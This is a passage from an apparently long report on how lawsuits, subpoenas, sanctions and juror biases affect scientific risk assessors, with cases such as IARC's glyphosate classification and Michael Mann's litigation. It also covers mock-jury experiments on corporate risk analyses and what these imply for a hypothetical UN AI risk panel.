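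Members of Congress took up the same points. The chairman of the House Oversight Committee had already asked the US National Institutes of Health in 2016 to account for the money it gave IARC. On 1 November 2017 the House Science Committee, led by the Texas Republican Lamar Smith, wrote to IARC's director, Christopher Wild, with questions that echoed the press reports. It wrote again on 8 December and raised the possibility of ending federal funding. IARC has published a dated list of the correspondence.

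Wild (2018) answered the questions in four pages and thanked the institutes for their support. He also asked the committee to respect the immunity of the agency, its officials and its experts, and the protection of its archives. Such immunity can stop a court from compelling an international body to hand over documents, but a legislature can still cut the body's grant. It also did not prevent Blair from being questioned as a witness or the draft from reaching a reporter.

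Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must produce documents, damaged Monsanto too. The law review article *Roundup Litigation Using Discovery to Dissolve Doubt* (2019) describes internal records that revealed public relations strategies for discrediting IARC. E-mails showed that Monsanto had drafted a March 2015 *Forbes* article that attacked the classification and appeared under an outside academic's name. *Forbes* removed the article and ended its relationship with the academic. Mother Jones reports that in December 2025 a journal retracted an influential 2000 paper that had found glyphosate safe, because its authors had not disclosed Monsanto's part in writing it.

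*IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests* (Infante, 2018) treats the congressional intervention as part of an industry campaign. The documents show that Monsanto planned its attacks on IARC, but they do not prove that it directed the committee's letters, since lawmakers who read the Reuters articles would have had questions of their own.

### What the critics got right

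The critics' complaint about Christopher Portier has some merit. Portier, an American statistician, chaired the advisory group that recommended glyphosate for review in 2014. He attended the 2015 meeting as an invited specialist while working part-time for an environmental organisation. He later became a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, and his opinion was one of three that allowed their federal cases to proceed in 2018.

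Wild replied that the advisory group had 21 members and recommended more than 80 agents. Portier could speak at the 2015 meeting but did not belong to the working group that wrote the evaluation. IARC had published his link to the environmental organisation and knew of no contract with litigators at the time. No participant, including Monsanto's observer, reported undue influence. This is a good answer to the charge that Portier rigged the result, but it does not address how his later work looked to outsiders. IARC said it had no authority over what he did after the meeting. A panel could reduce the problem by asking members and advisers to agree beforehand not to take paid work in related lawsuits for several years.

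The complaint about the Agricultural Health Study matters more to the science. The working group included the study's published results, which showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Blair knew of newer, unpublished data that also showed no link, and he acknowledged that they would have lowered the group's combined estimate of the risk. IARC replied that it never uses unpublished data. It added that Blair had also testified that nothing Monsanto's lawyers showed him had changed his opinion. An analysis of more than 54,000 pesticide users, published in 2017, again found no association between glyphosate and lymphoma.

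Even if the group had used those data, the label might not have changed. If the human evidence had dropped from "limited" to "inadequate", IARC's rules would still have allowed Group 2A, provided there was sufficient animal evidence and strong evidence that the substance causes cancer through a mechanism that also operates in humans. The group had found strong evidence that glyphosate damages genes. It could have used that rule to keep glyphosate in Group 2A, or moved it down to Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic".

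The animal evidence was crucial, and Tarone (2018), in *On the International Agency for Research on Cancer classification of glyphosate*, focuses his criticism on it. He accepts IARC's criteria and choice of studies for the sake of argument, but contends that the working group summarised the experiments incompletely. Reuters also reported that the draft included several statements that particular studies had found no tumours, and that these were missing from the published text. IARC answered that most of the changes concerned a review article co-written by a Monsanto scientist, which did not give enough detail for the group to check its conclusions. That is a legitimate reason to discount a source, but readers could not see IARC's reasoning because it keeps drafts confidential to protect members from outside pressure. When the draft leaked, IARC had to explain the changes after its opponents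 had described them.

### A label instead of a number

The word "probably" caused much of the trouble in court, because it sounds like the civil standard of proof. A number would have made the difference between IARC's "probably" and that standard much easier to see. The working group combined the studies of people and estimated that those exposed to glyphosate had about a 30 per cent higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 65 per cent. About 2 per cent of Americans develop the disease in their lifetime. If the estimate is right and the link is causal, exposure would raise that risk to about 2.6 per cent.

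Exposed people would have 30 extra cases for every 100 that would have occurred anyway. The chance that glyphosate caused a typical exposed patient's disease would be 30 in 130, or about 23 per cent. It would exceed 50 per cent only if exposure more than doubled the risk. Lawyers could not have presented a 23 per cent chance as "probably", and Monsanto's lawyers could have used such a figure to argue that most claimants would fail even if IARC was right. Claimants with unusually heavy exposure would have answered that an average did not describe them, and some courts would have let a jury decide.

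A label is also easier to write into law than a probability, because legislators do not have to debate and choose a threshold. California attached a duty to IARC's list without deciding how much cancer was too much, and the appeals court later found that the resulting warning misled the public.

If IARC had published a numerical estimate, the 2017 study could have lowered it by a few points. The category "probably carcinogenic" could not be adjusted slightly, and changing it would require IARC to convene a new working group, so both sides had reason to fight over whether the evidence had justified the original classification. An AI panel might prefer a category such as "credible catastrophic hazard" because it seems safer than a percentage. Glyphosate's history suggests that lawyers would treat the category as a finding of probability anyway, and that the panel would have no figure of its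 own to correct them with.

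## Lawsuits, subpoenas and sanctions against scientists

IARC spent years answering letters and document demands over glyphosate, although nobody had sued it. Other researchers whose findings angered a government or a company have suffered much more, often in proceedings they eventually won. The harm depends heavily on the method used against them. Resisting a demand for records mostly takes lawyers' time, whereas sanctions can cut a person off from the banking system before a judge has reviewed the case.

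### The attorney general and the e-mails

Michael Mann, an American climate scientist, helped create the "hockey stick", a graph of past temperatures that rises sharply at the end. The IPCC featured it in its 2001 report. In April 2010 Ken Cuccinelli, Virginia's attorney general, ordered the University of Virginia, where Mann had worked until 2005, to hand over his records. Karmasek (2012) reported that Cuccinelli was investigating whether Mann had used fraudulent data to obtain government grants. The order covered all of Mann's correspondence with various colleagues, according to the ACLU of Virginia's *Rector and Visitors of the University of Virginia v. Cuccinelli (amicus)* (2010). It also covered research drafts and handwritten notes, according to Halpern's *Virginia Supreme Court Rejects Subpoenas of Climate Scientists' Emails*.

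The university resisted for two years and spent more than half a million dollars on lawyers, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Court*. A lower court found that Cuccinelli had presented no evidence of fraud. In March 2012 the Supreme Court of Virginia permanently set aside his demands, but on a technical ground. The statute he used let him demand records only from a "person", which did not include a state agency like the university, the University of Virginia (2012) reported. A private university or research institute could not use that argument.

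Meanwhile, a conservative group, the American Tradition Institute, had requested Mann's emails under Virginia's freedom of information law. In 2014 the same court let the university withhold them, accepting that disclosure could harm recruitment and the free exchange of ideas as well as the university's finances. This ruling protected research more directly than the earlier one, but it only interpreted an exemption in Virginia's statute.

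### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Such a demand can be harder on a small organisation. In August 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed non-profit groups that had criticised it, while defending a lawsuit in which Elon Musk challenged its plan to become a for-profit company. At least seven groups said they had received subpoenas, according to Particle News. Six had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. OpenAI wanted information about their donors and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg.

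*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, received one subpoena for the group and another for himself. Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), he learned of his subpoena when a roommate texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. Johnston later complained that insurers had refused to insure the group because of the news coverage. Without insurance, it would have to pay for its own defence if anyone sued it.

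Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine part of the dispute with Musk. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Encode and The Midas Project denied taking any money from Musk.

### Two suits against researchers

The Stanford Internet Observatory studied how false claims spread online. In 2020 it helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked rumours about voting and reported some posts to the platforms. Conservative critics accused the researchers of helping the government censor Americans. A House subcommittee subpoenaed the observatory, and conservative groups sued it or its researchers three times, which cost Stanford millions of dollars, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. Stanford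 denied in 2024 that it was dismantling the observatory, but two years later a federal judge wrote that the observatory had lost its funding and leadership under this pressure and "ultimately wound down" (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026)).

America First Legal, a conservative legal group, filed one of the suits in May 2023 for Jill Hines, a health activist, and Jim Hoft, who runs the website The Gateway Pundit. The judge refused to dismiss the suit in December 2024 and let the claimants demand documents, a decision the group announced in *VICTORY*. He dismissed the case on 1 July 2026, finding that discovery had produced no factual basis for the claim that the researchers had coerced any platform.

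The accusation had some basis. According to extracts from the ruling in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, the researchers' files contained nineteen entries involving Hoft's website or its accounts, and in some of them the researchers recommended that platforms remove posts. But the platforms reviewed those reports under their own rules. *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Hines appeared in a single entry, which an analyst had marked as out of scope. Renée DiResta, who was a defendant, says she lost her job because of the attacks. The judge first barred the claimants from suing again and then, without explanation, changed his order so that they could.

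X Corp., Musk's social media company, lost much faster. It sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, after the non-profit reported an increase in hate speech on the platform. X blamed the group for "tens of millions of dollars" in lost advertising, according to YubaNet, and accused it of improperly obtaining data. Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit in March 2024 (*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd*, 2024). He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", The Nightly reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

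The Center's case ended within eight months, while the Stanford researchers' case took more than three years. The two cases involved different claims, but California also has a law that lets judges dismiss weak suits over speech before discovery begins.

### When the scientist sues

Mann was the plaintiff in an even longer case. In a 2012 post on a blog of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rand Simberg compared him to Jerry Sandusky, a football coach convicted of sexually abusing children. Mark Steyn then called Mann's research "fraudulent" in *National Review*. Mann sued both writers and their publishers for defamation.

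In February 2024 a jury found that Simberg and Steyn had defamed Mann. It awarded him $1 in compensatory damages from each writer, plus punitive damages of $1,000 from Simberg and $1 million from Steyn. Lyrissa Lidsky, a law professor, told Fortune (2024) that the gap between the compensatory and punitive damages might lead the judge to reduce the award. A year later Judge Alfred Irving cut Steyn's punitive damages to $5,000 (*Mann v. National Review*, Superior Court of the District of Columbia, 2025).

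The court had dismissed the claim against *National Review* in 2021, and Irving ordered Mann to pay the magazine $530,820.21 in legal fees, according to Manhattan Contrarian's *Trial of Mann v. Steyn* (2025), a blog post critical of Mann. The magazine had sought the fees under a local law against suits meant to silence speech. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put the total Mann owed his opponents at about $1 million. Irving also penalised Mann and his lawyers for misleading the jury about grants Mann had lost. In January 2026 Irving set the penalties at $11,404.80 to Steyn and $16,762.82 to Simberg, according to Hot Air's *Mann v. Steyn* (2026).

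Mann won about $6,000 and owed more than a hundred times as much, though an appeal could change either figure. Mann (2025) rightly stresses in *Update on NRO Defamation Litigation* that the jury's finding of defamation still stands. But an assessment author considering suing a critic can expect the laws that protect scientists' speech to protect the critic too.

### Visa bans and sanctions

Governments can punish researchers without suing anyone. In May 2025 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners he held responsible for censoring Americans. The policy's examples were government actions, such as fining platforms or threatening to arrest people over their posts. In December he used it against five people. Only Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had threatened X with penalties, had held public office. The others were Imran Ahmed, who heads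 the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse.

Ahmed was a permanent resident of the United States, so he faced deportation. He sued, and a judge issued an order protecting him a day later, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025). The State Department had also told consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, "compliance, and trust and safety", and to seek grounds for refusing those who had. AI companies employ people in some of these roles.

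The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, challenged the policy. On 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg suspended it, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by penalising a viewpoint. The coalition said that by then some members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and that it had suspended its events in the United States. These claims of harm come from the claimant itself, though the suspended events are easy to verify.

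Sanctions do more damage than lawsuits or subpoenas. Francesca Albanese, an Italian legal scholar, is the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned her in July 2025. He cited her recommendation that the International Criminal Court seek the arrest of Israel's prime minister, and her threatening letters to American companies. In a report that month, she had urged prosecutors to investigate corporate executives for their role in alleged war crimes.

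*L.C. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) describes the consequences of the sanctions against Albanese. She could not enter the United States or make or receive payments through the financial system. Several European banks refused her accounts, her husband's health insurer stopped paying her expenses, and Georgetown and Columbia universities cut ties with her. Her husband, an economist at the World Bank, lost positions there. The United Nations decided not to challenge the sanctions and told her in January 2026 that it could not authorise her to sue, so her husband and their American daughter, born in 2013, sued instead.

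Judge Richard Leon blocked the US sanctions on Albanese on 13 May 2026, writing that she had "done nothing more than speak" (Washington Examiner, *Judge overrides US sanctions on UN official*). A note published with the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia opinion suggests that no court had previously blocked a US sanctions listing on such a ground. An appeals court paused the ruling later that month, and the Treasury put her back on its list. The sanctions were still in force in late October, when the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called them "not acceptable" (Anews, *'Not acceptable'*, 2026).

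The government argues on appeal that the First Amendment does not protect a foreigner speaking abroad, according to JNS's *First Amendment doesn't protect Albanese's overseas speech, Trump admin says*. Leon had relied on Albanese's ties to Washington, where she has a home, used to live and gave birth to her daughter. A foreign panel member without such ties would have a weaker case.

Members of the UN's AI panel, like Albanese, are legally UN experts on mission, so they too might need the UN's permission to sue. The order used against her covers people who help the International Criminal Court pursue Americans or their allies, so it would not cover a forecast about AI. But a president can issue new orders under the same emergency-powers statute. A panel that publishes a global probability is a less obvious target than someone who calls for named executives to be prosecuted.

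### Counting harassment

Most threats and abuse never reach a court, so researchers use surveys to measure them. In 2022 the journal *Science* e-mailed 9,585 researchers who had published on Covid-19. Only 510 (about 5 per cent) replied, and 38 per cent of those reported at least one kind of attack. The question covered everything from personal insults to threats of violence, so a narrower one would have produced a lower figure.

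People who have suffered harassment are more likely to answer a survey about it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 scientists have been harassed. If half of them reply but only a tenth of the others do, 50 of the 140 replies come from victims. The survey then shows a harassment rate of 36 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. In the *Science* survey, the 38 per cent amounts to about 194 people, or 2 per cent of everyone contacted. The true rate could be anywhere above 2 per cent.

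*Nature* surveyed 321 scientists in 2021 who had spoken publicly about Covid-19, and 15 per cent said they had received death threats. In 2023 the campaign group Global Witness reported that 39 per cent of 468 climate scientists had experienced online abuse, as had 73 per cent of those who appeared in the media at least monthly. Self-selection probably inflates both figures, but to explain the whole gap it would have to be much stronger among the scientists who appeared often in the media. An AI panel's co-chairs, who present its findings to the press, should therefore expect more abuse than its other members.

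### Telling scrutiny from harassment

A subpoena can be legitimate scrutiny or harassment. Factors that help distinguish the two include how relevant the demand is to a specific allegation, how broad it is, whether a less intrusive request would have worked, and what the requester wants to achieve.

Cuccinelli's demand was weak on relevance and too broad. If he suspected false data in a grant application, he could have started with the application and the data instead of years of correspondence. OpenAI had a better argument for relevance, since a company may fairly want to know whether a rival is paying for a campaign against it. But it could have learned most of that by asking each group whether Musk had funded or directed its work. The questions about Meta also looked premature by the end of August 2025, when a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI's discovery into Musk's takeover bid and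 any role Meta played had to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

Hostile investigators sometimes find real faults, so their motives are the least reliable guide to whether their findings are sound. House Republicans opposed the climate chapter in the manual for American judges, and the e-mails they published showed that a man excluded as an author had kept editing it.

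That episode also supports the case for openness. Taxpayers fund much of this research and live under rules based on it, so they have a fair claim to know how scientists reached their conclusions. Scientists are also poor judges of their own conflicts of interest. Without compulsory disclosure, the public might never have learned that Monsanto drafted an article published under an academic's name.

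Scientists reply that critics can test a finding from its data, code and methods without reading the private arguments behind it. Colleagues discussing a draft need to try out ideas that may be wrong, and an opponent can later quote any of them out of context. If they expect that, they will talk by phone and leave a less complete written record. This is a good reason to keep drafts private but a weak one to hide payments or undisclosed authors, which published data would not reveal. A panel could reduce the demand for its drafts by publishing members' anonymised estimates and the rule it used to combine them.

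### What defences exist

A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) is a suit meant to silence someone. Under California's anti-SLAPP law, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The claimant must then show a reasonable chance of winning. If the claimant fails, the judge strikes out the claim and usually makes the claimant pay the defendant's legal fees. Judge Breyer applied this law against X.

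The law now offers less protection in federal court. Turner, Laidman and colleagues (2025), in *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal*, explain that defendants who lost an anti-SLAPP motion in that circuit could previously appeal at once. Since October 2025 they have generally had to wait, so a researcher whose motion a judge wrongly denies may have to go through discovery and a trial before appealing. The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024 for cross-border civil cases and gave member states until May 2026 to change their laws.

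Anti-SLAPP laws do nothing about a legislature's subpoena, a visa ban or sanctions. State versions also generally do not reach claims under federal law.

American researchers have no general privilege against subpoenas, but judges sometimes protect them. In *Dow Chemical v. Allen* (1982), a federal appeals court refused to make University of Wisconsin scientists hand over notes and data from unfinished animal studies, which Dow wanted for a hearing on a herbicide. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), another court protected two professors' confidential interviews. Criminal investigators have had more success. In 2013 an appeals court upheld an order for Boston College to hand over some confidential interviews with former Northern Irish paramilitaries, which police wanted for a murder inquiry.

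Money and allies matter as much as legal doctrine in these cases. Stanford and the University of Virginia could pay for years of litigation. The AAUP's *Brief for Amici Curiae American Association of University Professors* also gave the University of Virginia the support of groups representing professors, scientists and civil libertarians. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund began in 2011 by raising money for Mann's legal costs. Such a fund could struggle to help someone under sanctions, because Americans need a licence to provide money or services for that person's benefit. Albanese's family asked the Treasury whether Americans could help pay for their lawsuit, and their lawyers spent weeks trying to get an answer.

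## Experiments on how jurors react to written risk estimates

An organisation that never writes down the probability of a disaster leaves less for its opponents to subpoena. It might also do better in front of a jury, because nobody could show that it knew the probability. Researchers have tested parts of this idea on mock jurors. In the main experiment, the jurors punished a carmaker more heavily when it had weighed lives against money in writing.

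### The Ford Pinto document

The Ford Pinto was a cheap small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. In 1972 a Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind on a freeway, killing the driver and seriously injuring 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, later cut to $3.5 million. In popular memory, Ford had calculated that paying for deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair, and so left the Pinto as it was.

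According to Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Ford wrote the document behind this story in anticipation of a federal safety rule, and it covered fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford estimated the cost of a design change at $137.5 million and the benefit at $49.6 million. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz found that the figures covered American vehicles in general and that Ford meant them for regulators, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. His finding about the vehicles fits the total, since $137.5 million at $11 each would pay for changes to 12.5 million vehicles, far too many for one model. Even scholars repeat the popular version. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, writes that Ford rejected an $11 change to each Pinto that it expected to prevent almost 200 burn deaths.

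The document did seriously undervalue each burn death, at $200,000. Viscusi traces this figure to what courts typically awarded a dead person's family, which was mostly lost income. Economists instead use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from how much money people accept for small risks of death. If workers get an extra $910 a year for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. Ford's calculation would have favoured the change even at $1 million a death.

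A similar 1973 memo by Edward Ivey, a General Motors engineer, also valued a death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs' lawyers said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. The jurors awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, and one told Reuters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

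But people with terrible burns might have won a huge sum even without the memo, and an analysis that jurors found reasonable would not have become famous. An experiment can separate the effect of the analysis from the effect of the injuries.

### A price on ten lives

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) surveyed 489 American adults eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the main versions, the company could have prevented ten expected deaths for $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, but chose not to. The victims' families had already won $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard jury instructions, then decided whether to award punitive damages and, if so, how much.

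A sequel with 206 people, which Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, also discusses, tested other ways of presenting the analysis.

| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: an engineer's analysis, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
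| Sequel: analysis presented as part of wider safety work | 76% | $1 million |

The US road safety regulator used the $3 million figure at the time. The change cost $4 million per life saved, so the company had a good defence by that standard. Yet participants punished it most heavily when it had followed the regulator's method. Viscusi suggests that they treated the company's own figure as a starting point, or anchor, and went above it to send a stronger signal.

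In the no-analysis version, the company "thought there might be some risk" but did not think it significant. The experiment therefore compared a vague impression of risk with a calculation, and most participants wanted to punish the company in either case. Accounts of the study differ on whether an analysis also made punitive damages more likely. It did according to an abstract of the working paper, but in his published abstract Viscusi reported only that a sound analysis did not make them less likely. The effect on the size of the award is better supported.

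Explaining the purpose of the analysis seemed to help the company. Participants who read that version learned that similar studies had led the company to strengthen doors and add stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. Their median award was no higher than the award against a company that had done no analysis. The fall from 85 to 76 per cent is less convincing, because about a hundred people read each version and chance alone could produce a gap that large.

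Viscusi attributed his results partly to hindsight bias. MacCoun objected that every participant knew about the accident, so knowledge of the outcome could not explain the differences between versions. He thought the results might instead arise because ordinary people condemn trade-offs between lives and money that economists consider responsible. This could explain why participants punished a company more harshly for having done an analysis, but not why they made a company pay more if it had placed a higher value on lives, which anchoring explains better.

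*Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003) reviews a book that collected this research, some of which ExxonMobil had sponsored. Feigenson thought the experiments were generally sound but the interpretation was slanted against juries. The book's main test of an award is whether it deters companies efficiently, but punitive damages also exist to punish conduct that people find reprehensible. On that view, jurors who punish a company for a cold-blooded calculation may be doing their job. Even if they are, the company faces the same danger when it decides what to put in writing.

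### The flood in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would do about $1 million of damage.

American lawyers often define reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. If *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the resulting loss, then leaving out the precaution is negligent when *B* is less than *P* × *L*. In Duluth, *B* was $100,000 and *L* was $1 million, so the students only had to decide whether the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

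One group decided as members of a planning committee before any flood. The others acted as jurors after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups heard the same evidence from six witnesses. The river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge, and two dock inspectors disagreed about how often boats broke loose.

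Of the 25 committee members, 6 (24 per cent) would have hired the operator, while 15 of 26 jurors (58 per cent) held the city liable for not hiring the operator. In a third group, the judge warned jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently, but almost the same share, 14 of 25 (56 per cent), held the city liable.

The samples were small, so the size of the bias is much less certain than its existence. With both groups of jurors combined, the gap between foresight and hindsight was 33 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 11 to 54. The test of the judge's warning was even weaker. It had about 25 people in each group and could easily have missed a reduction of 15 points. Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledged that they had not told jurors the claimant carries the burden of proof, which may have enlarged the effect.

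Psychologists have since found the same pattern in other negligence scenarios, as recently as 2021. The bias against the decision-maker tends to grow with the severity of the harm.

Some apparent bias may be sensible reasoning. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that an outcome can be legitimate evidence of how likely it was beforehand. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5 or 20 per cent. If a flood comes in the first winter, the higher figure becomes four times as likely as the lower one, and the juror's best estimate rises from 12.5 to 17 per cent. But the city did not have that information when it decided, and the judge had told jurors to consider only what was available then.

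The city's disaster commission had warned in writing of the danger of a flood and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. Most students on the planning committee disregarded this advice, and most jurors found the city negligent for disregarding it. A written estimate of, say, a 4 per cent chance of a flood might have helped the city, because its lawyers could have set a figure from before the flood against the jurors' own. An estimate of 15 per cent would have made its defence much harder. Kamin and Rachlinski did not test the effect of either estimate.

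### Judges and deliberating juries

Judges decided the L'Aquila and Fukushima cases, so a bias confined to jurors would matter less outside the United States. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that a sample of state judges held fewer mistaken beliefs about risk than almost 500 potential jurors did. The judges were also less inclined to demand that a product carry no risk.

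MacCoun doubted Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie's claim that judges were much less prone to hindsight bias than jurors. At least two studies had found the bias in professional judges. According to MacCoun, Lempert argued in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* that the judges and jurors in Hastie and Viscusi's data were about equally biased, after allowing for differences in how the two groups were tested. A government therefore cannot assume that a judge will be free of hindsight bias when deciding whether its officials were careless.

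Real jurors also discuss the case before they vote. MacCoun noted that groups were somewhat less susceptible to hindsight bias than individuals. But Feigenson reviewed experiments with hundreds of mock juries in which deliberation made punitive awards larger and more variable. Deliberation might therefore save some defendants from being found negligent while making the punishment worse for others.

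### A panel is not a carmaker

These experiments do not show how a jury would treat an assessment panel. Viscusi varied whether the company had put a price on the expected deaths, and what price. He did not test the effect of estimating the danger, because he told his participants that ten deaths were expected whether or not the company had done an analysis. None of these experiments compared a number with a verbal warning or used a case about AI.

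A panel that publishes a probability is more like Duluth's disaster commission than like Ford, because it neither sells the product nor saves money by leaving out a precaution. The probability could still influence whether jurors think a precaution was worth its cost, but it isn't a sum of money, so it cannot anchor an award the way a value of $3 million per life can.

The results are more relevant to an AI company that uses the panel's number. If its staff estimated their own model's share of a 5 per cent risk and wrote that a safeguard cost too much for the lives it would save, their document would resemble the Ivey memo. A ministry that rejected a safety rule on the same grounds could face similar anger, although the law often protects governments from punitive damages. A panel would be more like the carmaker in Viscusi's study if its report argued that the economic benefits of AI justified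 the expected deaths.

### The incentive not to measure

Viscusi argues that carmakers learned from cases like the Malibu trial to stop writing risk analyses. In 2014 General Motors recalled millions of cars, many of them for faulty ignition switches. The company had told staff to avoid words such as "defect", and officials had classed the switch as a matter of customer convenience. At meetings, people gave what became known as the "GM nod", agreeing to act with no intention of doing so. The company commissioned an investigation, and the 315-page report mentioned no economic analysis of the switch's safety.

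Viscusi thinks fear of litigation helped create this culture, but he acknowledges the causal link is unknown. Managers may simply have disliked bad news. Companies also keep most of their internal analyses private, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that nobody wrote one.

Avoiding the calculation did not protect General Motors. The regulator fined it $35 million, then the maximum, for failing to report the defect. By January 2015, the administrator of the company's compensation scheme had accepted 50 death claims. Viscusi calculates that preventing even the 13 deaths the company first acknowledged would have been worth $118 million. The recall would have cost an estimated $100 million, so a proper analysis would have given managers a reason to fix the switch.

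The law also gives companies a reason to investigate. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific knowledge and test its products, so it could not defend itself by saying it had never looked. The International Court of Justice likewise expects states to seek out the science on environmental dangers. Silence is most tempting when a danger is obscure and nobody else is likely to discover it. Once an international panel has publicly warned of the danger, a company that has done no analysis will have to explain why.

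Viscusi proposes a safe harbour to encourage companies to measure risks. If a company analysed a risk using the federal government's methods and value of a statistical life, claimants could not use the analysis against it. The company could use the analysis in its own defence if the precaution cost more than it was worth. It would lose the protection if, according to the analysis, the precaution was worth its cost and the company still refused to pay for it.

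The proposal would work better for car parts than for AI catastrophes. Engineers can use crash records to estimate how often a latch fails. Without such records, an AI company could justify almost any decision by choosing a low enough probability. Claimants would need access to the analysis to challenge that choice, but the safe harbour would let the company keep the analysis out of the trial.

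## Surveys and text studies on whether fear of liability makes language vaguer

Viscusi suspected that General Motors avoided writing risks down because it feared litigation, but he could not prove it. Many scientists believe that the threat of a lawsuit or prosecution similarly makes official risk statements vaguer. Researchers have looked for signs of this among seismologists, psychiatrists and radiologists, but most studies measured either how much people feared legal trouble or what they wrote, not both.

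### One cautious sentence, several possible causes

The hypothesis is that assessors who fear legal consequences publish fewer numbers, wider ranges or more qualifiers than other assessors with the same evidence. Suppose two panels read the same research and privately put the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent, with a plausible range of 2 to 12 per cent. One panel publishes those figures. The other, whose members have just watched a colleague go on trial, writes that a disaster "cannot be excluded". That would be vagueness caused by legal fear. A panel that published "1 per cent" would be understating the danger without being vague.

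Readers cannot tell from a vague sentence alone why a panel wrote it. The members may be uncertain, or they may have kept only the wording that the most doubtful member would accept, as Maria Ressa suggested the UN's AI panel did. They may worry more about ridicule after a false alarm than about legal action. Government delegates may also have negotiated weaker wording.

These explanations make different predictions. If uncertainty is the cause, the language should become firmer as evidence accumulates. If consensus drafting is the cause, members' own drafts should be firmer than the joint text. Fear of false alarms should soften alarming findings but not reassuring ones. Political bargaining should change the text between the experts' last draft and the version governments approve. Fear of liability should change the language when the law changes or a famous case draws attention to it, even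 if the science stays the same.

Fear of liability might not make language vaguer. The L'Aquila defendants were on trial for reassuring people, so a nervous seismologist might respond by issuing more warnings. Soon after the verdict, Nerlich (2012) recorded fears that seismologists would stop working for the Italian state, and that they might issue many more warnings "just to be on the safe side". In *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"*, Etienne and Palermo (2012) argued that officials in countries such as Italy had sometimes played down risks with few consequences for themselves, and that the verdict might be changing this. The seismologist Thomas Jordan concluded that scientists should be more precise, stating the numerical odds of a catastrophe instead of using phrases such as "low chance".

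### Italian scientists after the verdict

*Sciencequake* (Tipaldo, Carriero and Pizzo, 2013) reports an online survey of 379 Italian researchers in June 2013, eight months after the convictions. Of these, 138 came from the mailing list of INGV, which Boschi had headed, and 241 from the list of GNGTS, a national geophysics group. Most believed that the ruling had made scientists less available to advise institutions (93.4 per cent of the INGV group and 82.4 per cent of the GNGTS group). About 70 per cent thought it had made scientists less available to talk to the public.

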